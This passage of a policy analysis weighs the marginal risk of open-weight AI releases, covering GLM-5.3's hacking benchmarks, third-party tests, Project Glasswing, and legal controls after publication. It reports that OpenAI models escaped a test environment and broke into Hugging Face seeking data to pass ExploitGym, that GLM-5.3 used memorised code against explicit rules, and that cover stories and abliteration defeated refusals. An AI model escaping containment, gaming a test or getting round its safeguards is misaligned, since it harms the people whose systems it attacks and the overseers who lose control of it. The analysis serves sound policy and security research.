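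The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. It also did not compare open models with closed ones. It measured what AI adds to the internet, but the marginal risk of an open release is what the release adds to the internet and existing AI models combined. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group a new open model without its safeguards and another group the existing models with theirs. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make such weapons.

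### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said it would wait two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners controlled access. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, after 11 days, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze.

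The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell the model. Companies that host models for others and have yearly revenue above $10 billion, mainly the largest cloud companies, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on two tests that show how much the marginal risk depends on the skill being tested. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and ExploitGym tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. The ExploitGym figures below are for the longer of the test's two time limits.

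| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 beats the best closed models by less than a point and the open Kimi K3 by only 4.5 points, so the test hardly separates the models any more. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 and more than three times as many as its own predecessor, though fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 could therefore play the release down by quoting CyberGym or play it up by quoting ExploitGym. ExploitGym seems more relevant, because building a working attack is the harder skill and the one that more people lack.

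These are Z.ai's own figures, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted at the announcement that nobody had independently verified the results. noze points out that, according to the notes on ExploitGym, the models Z.ai ran were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one Qwen model. The other numbers in that row seem to come from elsewhere and may have been measured under different conditions. Z.ai also claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026).

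GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training. So the weights it published in June could already be trained into a model more than three times as good at building attacks. An ordinary criminal could not have repeated that training, but another well-equipped laboratory might have. OpenAI's researchers had found that extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills. GLM-5.3's improvement suggests that their result was specific to that model, or to the 264 puzzles, and that a regulator should not rely on it for other models.

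In the model card, Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reported, however, that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so Z.ai must have expected the skill to improve, even if the speed was a surprise.

CAISI had found GLM-5.2 level in cyber skills with a closed model four months older. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI found the new model the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, and about four months behind leading American systems. The lag had stayed the same, while the model's ability to build attacks had roughly tripled by Z.ai's figures. Measured against the closed frontier, nothing had changed between June and August, but anyone defending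 a hospital network would now face attackers with access to a more capable open model.

### Anthropic's tests and the independent evidence

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete working attacks on Chrome's web-code software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the difference. In a second test, on 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. The older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

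By September, Mythos Preview was no longer the best model available, so the comparison with it is less alarming than it sounds. Fifty successes in 410 attempts is equivalent to about five in 41. In July's joint tests of Kimi K3, which appear to have used the same set of 41 Chrome flaws, the strongest models averaged 20 successes and Kimi K3 had none. If the two tests are comparable, GLM-5.3 brought open models a skill they had lacked but remained well behind the best closed models.

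Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. In another experiment the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. The latest updates would presumably have blocked that attack, but people have less time to install updates if criminals can produce an attack overnight.

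GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. The model refused openly malicious requests but complied with 64% of them once the testers added a false cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Anthropic also altered a copy of the model using "abliteration", which finds the pattern of activity behind a model's refusals and removes it from the weights. The copy refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

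Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper open ones, and it chose both the tests and the rival model to compare with GLM-5.3. That is a good reason to look for outside confirmation. The security firm Irregular provided some in October, when it reported on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Realtid adds that Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete any just two months earlier. In separate tests that were not identical, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve.

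Irregular's results and Z.ai's own scores both agree with Anthropic's general picture, but neither is a repeat of the 410 attempts. Z.ai's scores, like its critics' findings, show a large improvement in building attacks and a remaining gap to the best closed models. Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings.

Irregular found one reason to discount some of the high scores. When GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, it often reconstructed the original code from memory. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for something the model had already found. The model repeatedly used memorised code even when the testers explicitly forbade it. Remembering the original code is little help when the flaw was always in it, so such tests probably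 exaggerate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software. However, closed models also use memorised code, and the previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with GLM-5.3 are hard to explain by memory.

The release of GLM-5.3 added little to the ability to find flaws, but it substantially increased what people could do with a downloaded model to exploit them. The evidence for this increase is fairly solid because it comes from the developer, a competitor and an outside firm. It does not show how much harm followed.

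### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented harm from open models is still the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined in 2024. There is much less public evidence of their use in hacking. In one confirmed case, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software called LameHug in July 2025. LameHug sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5-Coder, which wrote commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

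The LameHug case confirms that attackers have used an open model, but the model probably added almost no risk. The commands were simple enough that a competent programmer could have written them in advance. LameHug also reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers didn't get the privacy that downloaded weights offer.

No one can reliably count the cyberattacks that use AI. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, but the evidence they cite comes from security analyses by AI companies. Anthropic could describe a large espionage campaign that used Claude, but no company could do the same for a campaign that used GLM-5.3 on a private server. The public record will therefore make closed models look like the larger part of the problem.

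Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks this privacy matters more than raw ability. He argues that criminal groups are rarely held up by any one task, and would gain most from a private assistant that could help with all of them and could break into a network and spread through it with only occasional supervision. If he is right, comparing the best open model with the best closed one misses much of the marginal risk, because a weaker model that nobody can watch may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one whose developer can close the account. His argument is plausible, but it is a forecast of how criminals will behave, and GLM-5.3's success in simulated networks is not evidence of that.

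## What wide access is good for, and whether it helps defenders more than attackers

A regulator also has to weigh the risk a release adds against its benefits. Supporters say open weights spread power more widely, lower prices, let outsiders do safety research, and give users privacy, control and independence from foreign suppliers. Many also believe wide access makes computer systems safer, because defenders get the same tools as attackers. If most of these benefits would remain after the newest weights were held back for some months, such a delay would sacrifice far less than a ban.

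### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft steered the effort, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. The list on Microsoft's website includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

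According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the letter was a response to Kimi K3, which had unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead. More than 200 start-ups had already written to the government on 22 July to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

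The July letter's signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models in general, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and not to treat all distillation as theft. They do not mention China or Kimi K3. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they give no figures for any of the benefits they claim, so evidence for them has to come from other sources.

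Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in an Anthropic post. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He added that it would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, because that government could keep its models private. He proposed instead to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

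Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Forlini notes that it may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can rent out machines to run models that others paid to train. Replit, a coding service built on other companies' models, benefits when those models get cheaper. Anthropic sells closed models, and cheap open ones could force it to lower its prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David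 Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition".

Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. Two measures he does support, on chips and distillation, would also slow down Anthropic's cheapest rivals, though mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too. OpenAI's and Google's interests are less clear. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* listed them with Anthropic as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, and then both signed the letter. Signing required little of them, since it did not commit them to publishing anything. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may mainly fear officials deciding which models a company can offer. The most credible statements are those that go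 against the speaker's own interest, such as Amodei's praise for harmless open models and the signatories' admission that weights cannot be recalled.

### What a delay would cost

If developers had to wait six months before publishing the weights of their strongest models, open models would match a new closed capability after about a year instead of about half a year.

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is good evidence of this, because users everywhere lost the model as a result of a single government letter. For most work, a downloaded copy of a year-old model would have been an adequate substitute. Open weights do less to limit the power that comes from having a better model than everyone else. A company can publish one model and keep a stronger one, as OpenAI does, and a government can train one in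 secret for its army. That advantage grows as open models fall further behind, which is a real drawback of delaying their release.

A delay also weakens competition, mainly at the top of the market. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone would welcome. In AISI's simulated attacks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a seventieth as much to run as Claude Opus, although it got less far. Under a six-month rule, Kimi K3 would have come out in January 2027 and competed with whatever the closed developers were selling by then. The loss would be smaller for routine work. The signatories themselves recommend that businesses save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

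Independent safety research depends on access to weights, but often not to the newest ones. The experiments on filtering and modular training described earlier used models with 5 or 7 billion parameters at most, which the researchers had trained themselves. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and if the release of their weights were delayed, outsiders would find it only after many people had come to depend on the closed versions. Amodei is right, though, that research on open weights does not always strengthen safeguards. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, grew out of such research, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

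Delaying open release would barely reduce the benefit of privacy and control. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines gets the same protection from last year's model as from this year's. The older model's output is somewhat worse, which matters more for difficult diagnoses than for summarising letters. Privacy and control is probably the strongest of the five benefits, because it follows directly from running the model oneself and doesn't depend on any forecast about markets or politics.

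Open weights similarly give only limited independence from foreign suppliers. After the June order against Anthropic, a French company had good reason to want a model that the US government could not switch off. An older open model would do if it was good enough for the job, but the company would still rely on someone else, most likely in China, to publish the next version. The July letter promises "American sovereignty", yet an American business that wants the best open weights has the same problem. Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping was making much the same case for openness at the time.

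### The argument about defence

The claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers depends on three premises: attackers will get advanced AI whatever the rules on open weights, defenders need comparably capable models to keep up, and defenders can act on what those models find before attackers do.

Some attackers will get the capability without an open-weight release. Governments can build or steal models, and criminals already get around the safeguards on closed ones. But a criminal without much skill or money who wants a strong model whose use nobody can monitor has to wait until a developer publishes one. He gets the capability a few months later, and software companies can use that time to fix their software.

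Attackers would have two advantages over defenders even if both had the same tools. The first is speed. An attacker can use a flaw on the day they find it, while a defender has to confirm it is real, write a fix, publish it and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then keep the details secret for about 45 more days so that users can update. The second advantage is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, but a defender has to deal with all of them.

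Defenders have advantages too. They can check new code before anyone else sees it, and every update they install permanently removes a flaw. If both sides received a powerful model on the same day, attackers would probably gain more at first and defenders more later, as the easily found flaws ran out. Amodei wants testing before release to determine which side benefits. Tests of a model can measure how well it attacks but not how fast people repair their software, which also affects the balance.

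### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to investigate. They had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted models to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

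This meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. The staff first tried closed models through their developers' APIs, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

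Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. By then OpenAI had admitted that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack. The models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for data that would help them pass ExploitGym, the attack-building test.

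The case is good evidence for having open models available, but it counts against the premise that defenders need models as capable as the attacker's. By Z.ai's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol solves more than seven times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, so the investigators succeeded with a much weaker model than the attacker's. They needed a model that would read hostile code and could be run privately. No restriction on open weights would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had never published the weights of the attacking models.

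GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time. If Z.ai had been required to wait six months before releasing it, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model. An older model might have been good enough, because analysing a log is easier than building an attack, but nobody seems to have repeated the work with one.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that they had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission", in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). In its own, more moderate statement, the company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that the experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Sacks went further and concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Sherman (2026), in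 *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes how odd it is that a Chinese model helped an American company against an American one. But Z.ai could neither see the investigation nor stop it, so Hugging Face depended on its supplier much less than a customer of a hosted service does.

Closed developers can reduce refusals by checking who their users are. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted security professionals. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A company in Hugging Face's situation that had enrolled in advance would probably have met fewer refusals, but it would still have had to send its log to Anthropic.

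### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted-access scheme for Claude Mythos Preview, tests whether defenders can use a head start. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic invited about 150 more in June. In the first month, the partners found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Big companies are still keeping up with repairs. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google repaired 62 Chrome flaws found by a later, unreleased Claude model, although that account comes from Anthropic.

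Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 such projects. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, counted the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Other totals come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shares of flaws repaired differ widely, mainly because each count starts from a different set of flaws.

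| Count | Flaws included | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Punto Informatico, October | About 135,000, nearly all found by partners | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| VulnCheck, 2 November | 37,966 findings from Anthropic's open-source scans | 217 | 0.6% |
| EconoTimes, 30 November | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 629 | 12% |

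*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 repairs as the result of the whole project. That is too harsh, because the figure leaves out partners' repairs to their own software. It probably also misses some open-source repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs while its detailed list showed 202. Maintainers could also hardly repair flaws they had not heard about, and at that point Anthropic had passed on fewer than 10% of its findings.

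Even so, repairs are falling further behind findings. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of listed repairs by 15. People have to check each finding before anyone can repair it, and many turn out to be minor or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 of the reports that Anthropic has made public. They said 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

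In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic says publishing them would expose users who have not yet updated their software. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, and has found evidence of real attacks using only two of them. We can't tell from that count whether the flaws were of little use to criminals or were repaired in time.

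The head start was also short. Anthropic wrote on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 12 weeks later, and in Anthropic's tests that model attacked Chrome's web-code software nearly as often as Mythos Preview did. The first partners had 20 weeks, counting from April. That is enough time for a company with its own security staff to fix a great deal, but most of Anthropic's open-source findings were still waiting for review months afterwards.

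Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that vetted access reached too few people. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had invited about 200 organisations. Cisco and Cloudflare had access to Mythos Preview and still signed the July letter. Wider access helps defenders who can repair their own code. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. But Opus 4.7 was a closed model on general sale and weaker than Mythos Preview, so these businesses needed neither the newest capability nor the weights.

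For software, the defence argument is strongest for organisations that can fix flaws quickly. It is much weaker for volunteers with a long queue of reports and for anyone who installs updates late. Publishing the strongest weights immediately would give all of them better tools for finding flaws, but most of them lack the time to fix what they find.

### Why biology is different

A software company can write one fix and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to each person. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The first of those vaccines was approved in December 2020, less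 than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so "years" is accurate only if it includes vaccinating most of the population. Even in less than a year, the virus spread around the world.

Giving defenders an equally good model would not remove this difference. The model might help them design a vaccine in days, but most of the delay comes after the design. Other defences are quicker to use once they exist. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation. None of these requires the public to have the weights of a model that can explain how to make the virus.

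Amodei's argument depends on models being able to give an attacker substantial help with laboratory work. The randomised trial of novices found no clear sign that models from mid-2025 gave such help, but it was too small to rule this out, and later models are stronger. A closed service provides some protection while this is uncertain. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned and reported their accounts.

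A well-staffed software company can repair hundreds of flaws in six months, but that is too little time to vaccinate a population, even if somebody knew which virus to prepare for. Delaying the release of a model with dangerous biological skills would therefore achieve little unless governments used the time to build general defences. Developers would do better to leave those skills out of the published weights.

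## Which controls still work after publication

Some people argue that governing a published model is practically impossible because nobody can recall the copies, safeguards do not bind the people who have a copy, nobody can see what those people do, and some country will always permit the next release.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights after publication. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral released that model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party can control it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, itself a leading publisher of weights, also points out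 that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out.

Users can remove refusals and filters from a published model, but they cannot easily add knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. Hosting companies can monitor their customers, who include most users of the largest open models, but nobody can monitor people who run a model on their own machines.

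The claim that some country will always permit release is a forecast, and at the frontier it depends mainly on the American and Chinese governments. Roughly 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI is under American or Chinese control, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (July 2026). China currently allows open release, but in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

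On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register such exports while the list is in draft, but it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop such releases if it chose. Open models near the frontier are available for now, but they may not always be. If both governments did restrict release, the strongest open models would come from countries well behind the frontier, probably for years.

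The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because the premises concern only the file and its developer. Someone who wants to do harm with the file also needs a computer that can run it, a way to reach victims, and sometimes physical materials. They also have to avoid arrest. Many governments restrict who can buy fertiliser that can be made into a bomb, even though the published instructions for making one can't be recalled.

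Whether a control is effective also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A control that stops nine attackers in ten is useful against fraud or ransomware, because the harm grows with the number of attacks. With a virus that could start a pandemic, the one attacker it misses may be enough. The impossibility argument is therefore weaker for common crime than for rare catastrophes. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can get it easily. Once weights are published, such a restriction almost always affects only who can get the capability easily, but that is still useful because many criminals take the easiest route.

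### A test case

Suppose someone takes a trillion-parameter open model that is good at hacking, removes its refusals, trains it further on attack code and posts the altered copy on an American hosting site. A criminal gang downloads it, runs it on rented servers in Malaysia, and uses it to lock a German hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

A model's size affects several of the controls. The table assumes 8 bits per weight and a download speed of 100 megabits per second. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the file sizes and download times but reduce the models' quality somewhat.

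| Parameters | File size | Download time | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 2,800 GB | 62 hours | 20 H200 chips |
| 1 trillion (the gang's model) | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 8 H200 chips |
| 27 billion (the smaller Qwen 3.8) | 27 GB | 36 minutes | One top-end gaming card |

### Sites that host weights

A hosting site can delete a file and ban the person who uploaded it, by choice or under a court order. Hugging Face eventually took down GPT-4chan, a model trained to imitate the hate speech on the forum 4chan, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times. It was still freely available elsewhere when *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) described the case.

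In the hospital case, deleting the file would prevent new downloads but wouldn't stop a gang that already has a copy. The site would also have to notice the model among thousands of others that people have altered to remove refusals. The original developer may have no right to demand its removal. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone publish altered copies.

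The uploader can also avoid posting a whole model by sharing only the fine-tuning changes, saved as a much smaller file that others apply to the original. To stop this, the site would have to find every such file or delete the original, which many businesses use for harmless purposes.

Hosting sites matter most for very large models. Few volunteers will store a 1,000-gigabyte file and send it to strangers, but a 27-gigabyte file can spread as easily as a pirated film.

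### Companies that rent out hardware

The gang needs a server with eight H200 chips. A cloud company that rents out such servers can ask customers who they are, refuse some of them and switch off a machine. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal measures such as takedown requests. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to do most of the misuse of the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and skill. They seem to overestimate how hard the models are to run, since AISI's long simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each, which any ransomware gang can afford.

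A cloud company usually does not know what a rented server is doing. It can see the payment details, the number of chips and the amount of traffic, but these may look much the same whether a model is answering shoppers' questions or planning a break-in. Inspecting the server's memory would destroy the privacy that makes open models attractive to hospitals and banks, so the company will act mainly after a complaint. Once investigators trace an attack to one of its addresses, the company can shut the server down and tell the police who paid. Attackers can hide their identity by using a stolen card, a front company or a reseller that does not check who its customers are.

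The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that policymakers overrate chip controls and underrate cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Better identity checks would make the gang's work harder and help police afterwards. But they would have to apply in Malaysia as well as the United States, and they wouldn't stop anyone from running a model on a gaming graphics card.

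### Companies that run models for customers

Many businesses pay a company to run an open model for them, and that company has the powers over these customers that the developer gave up. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the same research group's blog, Truth on the Market, argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act.

Checks by hosting companies could reach many users. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, according to National Law Review. All of those requests went through companies that could have checked them. But the figure leaves out people who run models privately, the users who most worry governments.

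One strict host achieves little, because a customer it bans can soon find another host. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence applies only to the largest hosts, which are the least likely to serve a gang. A government could require filters at every host, but only within its borders. The gang in the hospital case avoids model hosts altogether by renting a bare server and installing the model on it.

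Small models are easy to install. Harris reports that in 2023 one of his students took 15 minutes to install an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop. That model was far too weak to plan a serious attack, but once a dangerous model is as small, even a criminal with little skill will be able to run it without a hosting service.

### Criminal law

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whatever software the gang uses. German police can follow the ransom, ask Malaysia for the cloud company's records and charge anyone they identify. Criminals escape mainly by staying anonymous or by living in a country that will not extradite them. Smaller models help them stay anonymous, because a model run on a laptop leaves no rental records. AI may also let one person do what used to take a group, which leaves fewer accomplices who could give evidence.

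A law can also ban the tool itself. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. These tools have no legitimate use, so banning them would harm only offenders. But security staff have good reasons to keep a model that writes working attacks, and a ban on possessing one would criminalize them too. Prosecutors would probably have to prove that the person who uploaded the gang's model meant to help with a crime, and a note on the download page saying the model was "for research only" would make that harder.

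### Liability

The hospital could also sue for its losses. The gang is unlikely to pay, and the person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money, so the hospital's lawyers would probably turn to the original developer. Harris, who used to work at Meta, wants developers to be liable for negligence and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The developer would answer that a stranger had deliberately changed its product. The hospital would reply that everyone in the industry knows users remove refusals, so the developer should have expected it. In 2023 Harris thought it was unclear at best whether existing law made anyone liable in such cases.

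The hospital would then have to prove that the model caused the loss. The developer might escape liability by showing that the gang could have done the same with Kimi K3. The court would therefore have to assess marginal risk, and every new release would strengthen this defence for later defendants. The hospital would also struggle to prove which model the gang used, particularly if the model ran on a laptop that police never find.

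Liability works mainly before publication, by giving developers a financial reason to test their models and leave out dangerous material. That incentive affects only developers that a court can reach. A German judgment against a Beijing company may be worth little unless the company has property or customers abroad.

Liability can also deter university groups from publishing harmless models. The EU's revised product liability law, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption. Even then, only injured patients could claim, not the hospital, because the law compensates individuals rather than organisations.

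### Physical and financial bottlenecks

Some attacks need materials that a model cannot provide. Harris suggests regulating the suppliers of those materials, including companies that make synthetic DNA. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying. This can stop someone who has good instructions from a model but still needs to obtain the virus.

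A determined buyer might split an order among several companies, find one that does not screen orders, buy a desktop machine that makes DNA, or change the sequence until it no longer matches the screening list. Governments can make each of these harder by requiring every supplier to screen, having suppliers share information about suspicious orders, and building checks into the machines.

Suppliers can screen orders wherever the buyer's model runs, so screening stays just as effective as models shrink. It may become less effective as models improve, since a more capable model could help a buyer disguise an order. Universal screening is still one of the best answers to the impossibility argument, because it works even against someone who has a private copy with no safeguards, as long as every supplier they can reach takes part.

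DNA screening would not help the German hospital, but ransomware has bottlenecks too. The gang has to turn the ransom into money it can spend, often through a cryptocurrency exchange, and police can ask the exchange to freeze the funds. A hospital that keeps backups disconnected from its network may not need to pay.

### Export controls on weights

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. American law can do much more before publication than after it.

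The June order against Anthropic shows how far the government will go to restrict an unpublished model. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on its power over emerging technologies essential to national security and on its rules about military-intelligence users abroad. Treating access to a model as an export was new. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) considers it unsettled how these powers apply to AI.

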